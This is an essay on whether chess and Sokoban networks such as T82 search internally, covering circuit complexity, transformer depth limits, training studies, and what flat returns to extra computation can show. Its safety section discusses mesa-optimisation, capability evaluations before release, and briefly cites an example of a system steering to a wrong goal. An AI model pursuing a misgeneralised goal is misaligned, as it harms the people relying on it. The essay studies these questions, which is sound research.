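Chess engines are also selective. Most use alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than an alternative already examined. In the best case this reduces the six-move tree from 729 million endpoints to 53,999 without changing the result. The saving depends on having the result of one branch before entering the next, which a layer that extends all the lines at once does not have. The network would have to choose lines by how promising they look, much as a policy network ranks moves. It would tend to leave out moves that look bad at first,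 such as sacrifices, unless training had taught it to recognise the good ones.

### Circuits of constant depth

These counts depend on assumptions about how a network stores positions. Complexity theory can give limits that hold for any choice of weights, but only for inputs of growing length.

It does this by comparing networks with circuits. A *threshold gate* takes several yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes if enough of them are yes, possibly counting some inputs more heavily than others. A circuit connects many gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that a family of threshold circuits can solve with the same depth at every length and a number of gates that grows no faster than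 a polynomial, such as the cube of the length. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives formal definitions of TC⁰ and related classes.

A transformer layer computes weighted sums, products, divisions and comparisons. A threshold circuit of constant depth can do each of these operations if the layer's numbers have limited precision (roughly, a number of digits that grows only logarithmically with the input length). A fixed number of layers therefore corresponds to a circuit of constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, state that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if its depth is fixed and its width grows polynomially with the input length. The same holds if it receives polynomially many *padding tokens*, blank inputs that provide room for intermediate results but no information.

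The standard example of a problem thought to lie outside TC⁰ is *reachability*, which asks whether a path leads from one given vertex of a graph to another. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and links between them. Solving a Sokoban level is a reachability problem in which the vertices are arrangements of the boxes and the player, and the links are moves. A network that solves reachability has to follow the consequences of several steps, but it doesn't have to compare paths.

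Reachability in graphs whose links run both ways is *complete* for L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with only enough memory for a few pointers into the input. Complete means that very simple circuits can translate any problem in L into a reachability problem. If constant-depth threshold circuits could solve reachability, they could therefore solve everything in L. The same would follow if they could solve reachability in graphs with one-way links, which is complete for a class that includes L.

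Most complexity theorists believe that threshold circuits of constant depth cannot solve everything in L, but nobody has proved it. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) write the assumption as TC⁰ ⊉ L. The claim that a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve reachability on graphs of every size depends on this assumption.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also use the assumption to compare two ways of running a transformer more than once. Their task is to decide which of two vertices is connected to a starting vertex. A transformer can solve it by writing one long chain of steps, provided the chain's length may grow polynomially with the size of the graph. If it instead takes a majority vote over many chains of constant length, its accuracy falls toward 50% as the graphs grow. A majority vote is a threshold gate, so adding one keeps the system within TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal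 add that letting the chain grow with the logarithm of the input length is still not enough to leave TC⁰.

A simplified model shows, without relying on the assumption, how many steps such a chain may need. Each step looks up the neighbors of one vertex, and the graph consists of two separate paths of length $L$ with shuffled labels. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that $L-1$ lookups always find the answer, while any method limited to $(L-2)/2$ lookups is right exactly half the time. For paths of length 20, 19 lookups are enough and nine are no better than guessing.

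### Whether the conjecture fell in 2026

AI systems proved many long-standing conjectures in complexity theory during 2026, so papers from 2024 or 2025 are a poor guide to what is still open. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* described the lack of strong lower bounds for TC⁰ as a central open problem. (A lower bound proves that a problem needs at least a certain amount of computation.) Strong bounds were missing even for threshold circuits of depth three.

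*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by October 7, and none of the titles mentions a separation of TC⁰ from L. One result shows that access to random numbers does not let a computer with very little memory solve more problems, but it doesn't address whether threshold circuits of constant depth can match L. Another improves the lower bounds for circuits of depth three, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) pursues such bounds further. Both concern circuits made only of AND and OR gates. Threshold gates are much more powerful because they can count, so these bounds don't carry over to TC⁰.

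In late November, Anthropic published the year's largest result in this area, a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It shows that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

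Other lower bounds followed within a day. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports results on matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, and feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. None of the results he describes separates TC⁰ from L, and neither would a proof of P ≠ NP.

The conjecture therefore appears to have still been open at the end of November 2026. Given the year's pace, it may be settled soon, but a proof would only confirm what most theorists already assume about reachability.

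### Doubling the reach

If depth may grow with the input, even slowly, transformers can solve reachability. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that it is enough for the depth to grow with the logarithm of the number of vertices. Their transformer fills in a table $B$ with an entry for every pair of vertices. At the start, $B_0(i,j)$ is true if $i$ and $j$ are the same vertex or a link leads from $i$ to $j$. Each round then applies the rule

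$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \text{ is true if, for some vertex } k, \text{ both } B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j) \text{ are true.}$$

After the first round the table covers paths of up to two links, after the second up to four, and after the third up to eight. On a chain of vertices A to I, the third round finds that A leads to I because the second had found that A leads to E and E to I. A method that followed one link per round would need eight rounds.

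Each round takes two layers, one to check both halves of every path and one to combine the results over all $k$. The transformer also uses 17 layers to set up the table and one to read out the answer, so a graph with $n$ vertices needs $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers. Since rounding up adds less than one, a transformer with $d$ layers can handle any graph with up to

$$n = 2^{(d-20)/2}$$

vertices. With 32 layers, the depth of some small language models, this gives $2^6 = 64$ vertices. With 60 layers it gives $2^{20}$, or about a million. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction mentions 128 vertices for 32 layers, which follows from the exact layer count, because seven rounds need $18 + 14 = 32$ layers. The formula is simpler but gives up a factor of two.

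For a 15-layer network the formula gives less than one vertex, so it guarantees nothing about T82. But it only gives a depth that is sufficient, and doesn't rule out that shallower transformers could succeed too. Fifteen of the 17 setup layers only work out which pair or triple of vertices each token stands for. The input already has one list of numbers per square, so T82 might not need those layers. If all 15 of T82's layers went to doubling, they would allow seven rounds, enough for paths of up to 128 links.

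To reach this speed, the construction needs $n^3$ padding tokens, one for each way of joining two half-paths. That is 262,144 tokens for 64 vertices and about $10^{18}$ for a million vertices. T82 has 64 tokens, one for each square.

The doubling method is also poorly suited to chess. It can join two half-lines in the middle only because its table covers every pair of vertices. For the 27,000 positions at the end of a three-move tree, the table would need 729 million entries. The reachability problem's input also lists the whole graph, while a chess network receives only one position and must compute the others.

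The opponent causes a further difficulty. White has a forced win if some White move leads to a position in which every Black reply still leaves White winning. Working this out means evaluating a circuit in which White's turns are OR gates and Black's are AND gates, and Merrill and Sabharwal list circuit evaluation among the problems that transformers of logarithmic depth probably cannot solve. (This depends on another unproved conjecture, that some problems solvable in polynomial time cannot be sped up drastically by parallel computation.)

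If no position occurs twice in the tree, the circuit is a formula, a simpler object that can be evaluated by circuits of depth logarithmic in the size of the tree. But a tree that extends $m$ moves has about $30^m$ positions, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about $4.9m$, so the depth still grows in proportion to the number of moves. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing better than the direct design, which uses a fixed number of layers for each move.

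### Depth, width and communication

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) classifies graph problems by the depth and width a transformer needs to solve them. In the table, $N$ is roughly the number of vertices plus the number of links, width is the number of values kept for each token, and $\epsilon$ is any small positive constant. The depths and widths are enough for the examples shown, up to constant factors.

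| Class | Examples | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval tasks | Counting vertices, checking for one link | 1 layer | $\log N$ |
| Parallelizable tasks | Connectivity with two-way links | $\log N$ | $N^{\epsilon}$ |
| Search tasks | Shortest path, reachability with one-way links | $\log N$ | $N^{1/2+\epsilon}$ |

Some other parallelizable tasks, such as checking a graph for cycles, need either padding tokens or the larger width in the last row. This class of problems is called "search tasks", but solving one doesn't always involve comparing plans. Finding the shortest path does, because it requires choosing among routes by length.

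Sanford and colleagues also prove, without assumptions, that to solve connectivity, cycle detection or shortest path, a single-layer transformer needs a total width, summed over its attention heads, that grows almost in proportion to $N$. They also show that, if a separate conjecture holds, a narrow transformer needs a depth of at least order $\log N$ for parallelizable tasks, even with polynomially many padding tokens.

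Their model allows each token to apply any function to its own list of numbers, so the limits come entirely from how much information attention can move between tokens. The calculation in T82 also depends on moving information between squares. For example, one head carries information from h4 to g6 about the rook's future mate.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) proved that look-ahead can grow exponentially with depth. The paper covers *depth-first search*, which follows one path as far as it goes and, at a dead end, steps back to try another branch. The transformer reads a list of the graph's links and writes out the search one vertex at a time, so the search takes many passes. Two layers are enough to choose a valid next vertex in each pass. One layer can also do this, but its size (heads times width times precision) would have to grow with the square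 of the number of vertices, while the size of a two-layer model needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of vertices.

Before it chooses, the transformer with $k \ge 3$ layers can check whether the target lies within $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps, and each further layer increases that distance.

| Layers | Steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 129 |
| 15 | 4,097 |

The first layer copies information about each link to where later layers can use it, and the second collects the neighbors of each vertex. Each later layer except the last doubles the distance covered, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's method. The last layer looks for an unvisited neighbor from which the target is close enough. If several qualify, the transformer takes the one that comes first in a fixed order, even if another is closer. It therefore checks several options in each pass but does not rank them, which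 is look-ahead and at most a very crude form of search.

The limits from counting positions still apply to a 15-layer transformer that can look 4,097 steps ahead. It does this on a graph that the prompt spells out in full, and it needs a separate place for every vertex in the list of numbers it keeps for each token. If the vertices were 27,000 chess positions, each list would need at least 27,000 numbers, compared with 768 in T82. Following a long path takes few extra layers, but adding layers doesn't shorten the lists needed for many positions.

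### What training finds

These constructions show that suitable weights exist. Training might not find them, though on some problems it does. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track the result of a long series of shuffles of five objects, which is much like following one given line of play from move to move. They counted a transformer as succeeding on series of a given length if the best of several training runs was at least 95% accurate at that length.

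A six-layer transformer of width 512 handled about 23 shuffles. Doubling the width added only about seven, while adding about five layers doubled the number. The theory predicts that depth helps much more than width on such problems.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) examined the inner workings of a small transformer trained to find the path from the root of a tree to a goal. The transformer starts at the goal and moves toward the root one level per layer, so the number of layers limits how far it gets. It also works on other sections of the path at the same time and stores the results at spare tokens.

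This is look-ahead, but the task needs no search. Every vertex in a tree has only one parent, so a network that works backward from the goal never has to choose between branches. Ma and Sojoudi make the same point about earlier proofs that transformers can learn pathfinding, most of which concern trees.

Graphs with several routes are harder to learn. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on reachability with practically unlimited data. With well-chosen training examples, the networks learned to compute the set of vertices reachable from each vertex and to enlarge these sets layer by layer, much as in the doubling construction. They struggled more to learn the task on larger graphs, and adding parameters did not fix this.

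The training data may be part of the explanation. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2026, first released in October 2025), Ye, Fu and colleagues studied a simplified transformer whose attention multiplies three copies of its current table in each layer. The distance it covers triples with every layer, so $L$ layers can handle distances of up to $3^L$ links. They proved that this limit is exact when the weights are not negative. In experiments, two-layer networks were over 99% accurate for pairs of vertices up to 9 links apart, and three-layer networks for pairs up to 27 links apart. Both became unreliable beyond those distances.

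Ye, Fu and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But the share of graphs they got completely right fell to nearly zero when the test graphs consisted of two separate chains of ten vertices, or two groups in which every vertex links to every other. The longest distance in these chains is nine links, so two layers should have been enough. Adding layers and tuning the training settings did not help.

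The networks had learned to treat two vertices as connected if both have many links. This shortcut usually works on random graphs. It fails on the two groups, where every vertex has many links but none connect the groups.

Some of the training graphs encouraged the shortcut because they had connected vertices more than nine links apart, too far for two layers to find the connection by following links. The network could still do better on these graphs by guessing from the number of links, so training reinforced the guessing. When Ye, Fu and colleagues removed these graphs from the training data, the two-layer transformer learned a method that also worked on the chains. Including a small share of graphs with longer distances did no harm.

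A network can also fall short of the distance it is able to handle if its training data is too easy. In this setup, a one-layer network can handle distances of up to three links, but it failed at three when trained only on distances of one or two.

If the same holds in chess, distilling a deep search may encourage heuristics. Leela's networks learn from visit counts produced by hundreds of simulations, and many of those counts probably depend on lines that 15 layers cannot follow. In such positions, a network that guesses from the look of the board will match the target better than one that calculates a short line and stops. T82 still looks ahead, so this pressure does not eliminate calculation, and BT4's mistake with the pawn on g2 is what one would expect from a network that mixes the two. This is only an analogy, because nobody has sorted chess training positions by how far ahead a network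 would have to look.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can produce a search method, but only for the two-layer version of their transformer. They fix the first layer in advance, train only part of the second, and use training examples that all share one graph structure with shuffled labels. On 300 random 16-vertex graphs, the trained network eventually chose a valid next step in all 64,325 situations tried. They do not show that training also finds the layers that extend the look-ahead.

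### Growing boards and the 8-by-8 board

Chess and Sokoban also have versions played on an $n$ by $n$ board, with more pieces or boxes as $n$ grows. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to decide who wins from a given position in this version of chess grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. Their proof leaves out the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. In 1997 Joseph Culberson proved that general Sokoban is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe that it also needs more than polynomial time, but this is unproved.

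The work a transformer does in one pass grows only polynomially with the length of its input, so no transformer of this kind can play perfect chess on boards of every size. This conclusion does not depend on the TC⁰ conjecture or any other. Thinking steps would not change it unless their number grew faster than any polynomial.

The same theorem applies to AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move and to Stockfish with a fixed number of seconds. Both search, but neither can play perfect chess on every board size. The hardness of chess is therefore no reason to think that a network does not search, because it limits every method that uses a modest amount of computation. The theorem also concerns perfect play in every position, and all strong players fall well short of that.

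Results about how circuits grow with input size place no limit on a network that plays on the ordinary chess board. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, which allows at most $13^{64}$, or about $10^{71}$, arrangements, most of them illegal. Other relevant facts, such as whose turn it is and whether castling is still allowed, multiply this by a limited factor. A circuit with a separate gate for every possible position could output the best move after only a few layers, without searching. Nobody could build it, but the definition of TC⁰ allows it, because the definition limits only how the number of gates grows with the input, not the number for any single input length.

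Sokoban shows how much easier a problem can be when its size is fixed. A level in Guez and colleagues' set has at most 64 squares inside its border walls, so four boxes and a player can be arranged in at most about 38 million ways. An ordinary computer can check them all, even though Culberson proved that Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete. That hardness didn't cause the DRC network's failures on large zig-zag levels either, because those levels have a simple solution.

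A network such as T82 is limited mainly by its 15 layers and the 49,152 numbers that pass between them. These limits rule out searching all moves to a depth of six, but not comparing the knight sacrifice with one or two quiet alternatives.

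## What flat returns can and cannot show

The first premise of the argument from flat returns is that any system that searches performs better with more computation. The second is that the system under test does not. If both are true, the system does not search. The second premise is a measurement, and nobody disputes it for a single pass through a network such as T82. The first is a general claim about search, and a very simple chess program shows that it is false.

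### A search that always stops after three moves

The program lists its legal moves, every reply to each, and every move that could follow the reply. In a typical position this gives about 27,000 final positions. It scores each one by counting pieces, with checkmate worth more than any amount of material. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the best third move and the opponent the most damaging reply, and plays the first move with the best result. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle it plays knight to g6, because the final positions it scores include the rook's mate on h4.

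This program searches by definition, since it generates alternatives, evaluates their outcomes and picks the best. Its returns to extra time are flat because it stops once it has scored the last position. Given an hour, it would choose the same move, and a faster chip would only make it choose that move sooner.

If the programmer raised the search depth from three moves to four, the program would examine about 30 times as many positions and probably play better. The curve is flat because a constant in the code fixes the depth, not because of how the program chooses among the lines it examines.

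The programmer could also remove the loops, since a loop that always runs the same number of times can be written out as one long sequence of additions, multiplications and comparisons. The program would then have the structure of a feed-forward network, though a far larger one than T82. A fixed sequence of steps can therefore carry out a search, provided the search needs no more steps than the sequence contains.

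A defender of the argument might claim only that a searching system performs better with more computation if it can use it. That is much more plausible, but the argument then also needs the premise that the system can use the extra computation. A policy network cannot, by construction. Its curve would be flat whatever its layers computed, so measuring the curve provides no information about them. A recurrent network may be able to use extra computation, and if it can, the measurement provides some evidence about whether it searches.

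### Why a searching system can have a flat curve

Lacking a way to use extra computation and stopping at a fixed depth are only two of the possible reasons.

| Reason for the flat curve | A case |
|---|---|
| The system has no means of using more computation | T82 runs its 15 layers once, although Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside it |
| The search has a fixed depth | The three-move program |
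| The system already takes the time it needs | The Sokoban agent of Taufeeque and colleagues walks in circles before it commits to a push |
| The task is at its ceiling | The agent of Guez and colleagues solves 99% of unfiltered Sokoban levels |
| Extra steps fall outside the training | The same type of Sokoban network gets slightly worse beyond 16 thinking steps |
| Later layers override the result | T82 drops winning moves that its middle layers rank first |
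| The evaluation of positions is the bottleneck | The tree search of Ye and colleagues stopped improving after about 50 simulations |

Only the three-move program and the tree search of Ye and colleagues are undisputed examples of search. The other rows come from networks that look ahead or plan, but the mechanisms in those rows would flatten a searching network's curve in the same way.

When an agent already solves nearly every level, noise could easily hide a real benefit from extra computation. On medium levels, six thinking steps fixed about 29% of the Sokoban agent's failures. If they fixed the same share of failures on the unfiltered levels and caused no new ones, the success rate would rise from 99% to 99.3%. The standard error of a success rate near 99%, measured on 1,000 levels, is also about 0.3 percentage points.

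Even when a success rate is far from its ceiling, it can fail to reflect changes inside the agent. The single-layer agent DRC(1,9) in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gained so little from thinking steps that a tester might well call its curve flat. But the plan that probes decoded from its state improved steadily over the 45 extra runs, and by a good deal more than its results did. Editing that plan redirected the agent.

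A finer measure than the success rate can reveal an effect of extra computation on problems that a model already gets right. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* studied transformers that repeat the same four layers and have to chain facts together. For example, to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to find the performer first. The researchers recorded the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. This gap can change while the top answer stays the same. As the number of repeats grew, it rose to a peak and then shrank, for both short and long chains.

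Some of the same models had a loop but had not learned to benefit from running it longer. When the researchers used a fixed number of repeats in training, extra repeats at use helped only if that number was above four. Among models trained on chains of up to 12 facts, one trained with six repeats could handle 14 facts when allowed more repeats, and one trained with eight could handle 19.

A plateau can also be temporary. One common rule stops a looped model early when its output hardly changes from one repeat to the next. In these experiments, the rule often stopped the model too soon, because its output had settled only briefly and still spread probability over several answers. The researchers got better results by also requiring a confident answer before stopping. A tester who compares only a few neighboring amounts of computation could likewise mistake a temporary plateau for a lasting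 one.

An override and a poor evaluation both lead to a bad move, but they respond differently to an outside search. In 97.0% of Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles, T82's value output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move T82 plays, so a small outside search usually corrects the choice. Ye and colleagues attribute their system's errors to the value network itself, in which case more simulations add more wrong values to the tree.

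Testing a system that already takes the time it needs requires cutting its computation short, as Salla and Stepputtis did, instead of adding more.

### How far a flat result should move the odds

The evidence can be put into numbers with Bayes' rule. Let $S$ stand for "the system searches" and $F$ for "its returns are flat". Then

$$P(S\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(F\mid S)\,P(S)+P(F\mid \text{not }S)\,P(\text{not }S)}$$

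The probabilities that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose that a tester thinks search and no search equally likely, and that the network has no known means of using extra computation. A flat curve is then nearly certain either way, say 95% likely if the network searches and 99% if it does not. The small difference allows for the chance that the tester has overlooked some way in which the network can use time, which would help a searcher more often. The result is

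$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.99}=0.49$$

so the probability of search falls from 50% to 49%.

Now suppose that the network has a recurrent state and that training has taught it to use extra steps. If it searches, it would usually gain from more steps, so a flat curve is less likely, say 30%, which leaves room for ceilings, pacing and the other reasons in the table. If it does not search, suppose the probability of a flat curve is 95%. With a starting probability of 50%, the probability of search then falls to $0.15/(0.15+0.475)$, or 24%. A different starting probability would change this result.

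| Probability of search before the test | After a flat result, no means of using computation | After a flat result, trained means |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 49% | 24% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% |

Someone who was fairly sure that a network searches should still think so after a flat result, even if the network was trained to use extra steps.

The 30% figure assumes a careful test. The Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues gained nothing from thinking steps on 12 of 23 level collections, although it clearly gained on others. If flat curves were that common (52%) among searching networks, a flat curve would lower a 50% probability of search only to 35%.

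The 95% figure is probably too high, because recurrent networks often gain from extra steps without searching. The maze network that closes off dead ends never compares routes, and a looped transformer that chains facts has no alternatives to compare. If only half of the networks that don't search have flat curves, a flat result lowers the probability of search from 50% to 38%. A rising curve raises it to only 58%, compared with 93% under the original figures. With these numbers, the test is better at detecting step-by-step computation than at detecting search.

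Repeating the test helps less than it seems to. With the original figures, two independent flat results would lower the probability of search to 9%. But a network that never learned to use more than a few steps will give flat results on every task for the same reason, so the second result adds almost nothing to the first.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

The best case for taking flat returns seriously comes from the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation, which Beren Millidge set out in the post published by Conjecture. In chess terms, a direct optimiser works out

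$$a^*(s)=\arg\max_a V(s,a)$$

afresh for every position $s$, where $V(s,a)$ is the value of move $a$. An amortised optimiser does its optimisation once, during training, over a set of positions with known solutions:

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[L\bigl(a^*(s),\,f_\phi(s)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $f_\phi$ is the network, $\phi$ its parameters and $L$ a penalty for differing from the solution. At the board, it only evaluates $f_{\phi^*}(s)$.

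Millidge argues that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution, while an amortised one ends up with the best possible model of its training data. If the data don't contain a solution, more computation won't produce one. A direct optimiser with enough computation can therefore behave in ways its past behavior wouldn't suggest, while an amortised one should stay close to the behavior it learned from, apart from errors in generalising. On this view, safety work on direct optimisers has to concentrate on the objective, while for amortised ones the choice of training data also matters. Millidge expects the first very capable AI systems to be mostly amortised hybrids, but is unsure.

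If that is the distinction that matters, flat returns are a natural sign to look for, because a direct optimiser normally uses extra time to search a larger tree. Millidge thinks training could produce a direct optimiser inside an amortised network, but expects a powerful one to be "quite challenging" to build because current networks have a fixed-length forward pass, with no recurrence or support for branching. The post adds that this may change as networks grow. One reader agreed that, leaving aside extremely deep networks, serious deliberation probably needs some kind of iteration.

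People who hold this view can accept that the three-move program searches. They worry about search that continues until it finds something nobody anticipated, and a fixed pass can't continue. T82's layers can fit only a limited number of lines, which supports their view. Whatever a network of that size does in one pass, it examines only a tiny part of the tree that Stockfish or AlphaZero would.

Another reader replied that the link between optimisation and recurrence comes from textbook graph search, and that nobody knows which architectures a direct optimiser needs. Feed-forward networks are a very large class. A third point was that language models imitate goal-directed people well, so something close to search might happen inside a forward pass. The reply was that training on so much data could also produce heuristics that only look goal-directed.

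The discussion had little evidence about what happens inside networks. The later studies of Leela and of Sokoban agents have supplied some, and it supports neither side completely. They found look-ahead in networks without recurrence, including what is probably a plan in one ResNet, but they have not demonstrated that any of these networks compares outcomes.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, go further than the critics. They propose that transformers perform well because their architecture favors learning an optimisation process that runs within the forward pass. If so, transformers tend towards the kind of computation that Millidge thought hard to fit in. It need not be search, though. A method such as gradient descent improves a single answer step by step and never compares several plans. Millidge mentions an early example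 of this sort, language models that learn to solve linear regression problems and may do so with an internal procedure like gradient descent.

Using the distinction between direct and amortised optimisers to defend the test has a more basic problem. The distinction concerns how a system arrives at an answer, while the curve measures what happens when the system gets more time, and the first does not always predict the second. The three-move program is a direct optimiser, but its returns are flat. The looped transformers that chain facts learned their task from examples, as an amortised optimiser does, and their returns are steep within a certain range.

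### A limit on what time and hardware can add

A flat curve shows that more time or a faster chip will not improve a system's decisions, whatever goes on inside it. For a policy network, this limit is exact and can be established without an experiment.

Flat returns may be enough for some safety arguments. Suppose a developer tests a network before release and finds that it can't do some dangerous task. If the network could become stronger just by running longer, a user with a hundred times the computation might get a different result. If returns are flat, the developer can rule out gains from running longer without knowing whether the network searches.

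For a recurrent network, the limit applies only to the amounts of computation tested. A tester who stopped at 64 thinking steps would have missed the one level that the Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues solved only with 128.

The limit also applies to each decision separately, so a faster chip still lets the same network make more decisions per second or play more games at once, which can matter in some settings. The limit doesn't show that the fixed amount of computation is harmless. In the red-door example of Hubinger and colleagues, the system uses the competence it already has to steer to the wrong place.

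The most serious gap is that anyone who can run the network can add an outside search to it. Tree search made Leela's network far stronger in the 2024 tournament and recovered nearly all of T82's forgotten puzzles, without changing the network's parameters. An outside search needs only the network's outputs and a way to generate the positions that follow each move.

Predicting the result of a move is easy in chess because the rules determine it exactly. Millidge points out that planning has struggled where there are very many possible states and actions, where chance plays a large part, or where information is hidden. An outside search may therefore add less to a network in these settings. But simpler forms of search need no model of the world. For example, a program can sample a hundred answers from a language model and keep the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. The improvement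 then depends on how good the scores are.

A safety argument from flat returns therefore also has to show that nobody will add such a program. That depends on who has access to the network and what they will do with it, so measurements of the network alone cannot support it. The limit also applies only to a network that has stopped learning, because the developers could train it further, as in AlphaZero's loop.

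### Tests that would separate the hypotheses

Changing a network's activations gives the most direct evidence. Jenner's brief experiment with two separate mates could not settle whether T82 compares outcomes, because each mate alone may push the evaluation close to its maximum. A better version would use less extreme outcomes, such as one line that wins a rook and another that wins a pawn.

Researchers could then copy in activations that make the network predict that the pawn line eventually wins a queen. If the network compares outcomes, it should switch to the first move of that line. If it scores first moves by how familiar the position looks, a change at the end of the line should matter much less. The researchers would have to check that the copied activations changed only the predicted outcome, because damage to the rest of the computation could also cause a switch.

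A failure to find such a mechanism would be weaker evidence, because the researchers might have looked for the wrong thing. Bush and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a DRC agent on a small version of Pac-Man. They could barely detect the map of future moves that they had read easily in Sokoban. A version limited to the next 16 steps worked better. The agent seemed to plan towards nearby targets instead of to the end of the game, so the network probably did not need to store the information they first probed for.

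Harder problems remove the ceiling, and longer ones can distinguish a search of fixed depth from stored heuristics. A network that follows lines for a fixed number of moves should do well up to that length and much worse just beyond it. A network that relies on familiar patterns should get worse as the patterns become rarer in its training data, whatever the length of the line. The mate puzzles used so far don't separate length from rarity, because long mates are presumably also rarer. A better set would contain short and long combinations that are equally rare. Failure on larger problems would not by itself show that search is absent. The Sokoban network plans a route but still fails on big zig-zag levels because the plan fades.

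Training networks of different depths can show how the length of the lines a network can follow depends on its number of layers. If the layers unroll a search, each additional group of layers should extend the longest line the network handles. More layers also bring more parameters, which would help a network of heuristics too, but repeating the same layers adds depth without adding parameters. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* trained networks this way and found that the longest chain of facts a model could learn generally grew with the number of repeats, although models with seven and eight repeats both stopped at 16 facts.

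In the same experiments, the researchers taught models a set of individual facts but left some of them out of every two-fact question in training. An ordinary transformer never learned to combine the left-out facts, even with as many layers in total as a looped model that did. Its early layers could find the first answer, but its later layers did not have the fact needed for the second step. If chess knowledge behaves similarly, a feed-forward network has to learn knight attacks separately for the current position and, in later layers, for a position two moves ahead.

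Researchers could also give the network a recurrent state that it can use, but running T82's layers a second time would not do this. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) found that recurrent networks trained on easy problems could solve harder ones with more iterations, while the layers of feed-forward networks had specialised jobs that could not usefully be repeated. The chess network would need new training with shared layers, preferably with a number of repeats that varies between training batches.

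Before measuring returns, the researchers should check that the new loop is stable. Anil and colleagues found that a network's answers to unfamiliar problems tend to be right when it settles into the same state from different starting points. Training that encouraged this improved results on harder problems, and training that discouraged it made them worse. If the retrained chess network ended up in different states from different starts, a flat curve would more likely reflect an unstable loop than an absence of search. The researchers should also try cutting its computation short, because returns could be flat if the network already runs for as long as it needs.

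If such a network became stronger with more repeats, that would show that its architecture and training data can support step-by-step calculation in chess. The result would not apply to T82, whose parameters come from a different training run, so conclusions about T82 depend on the interventions.
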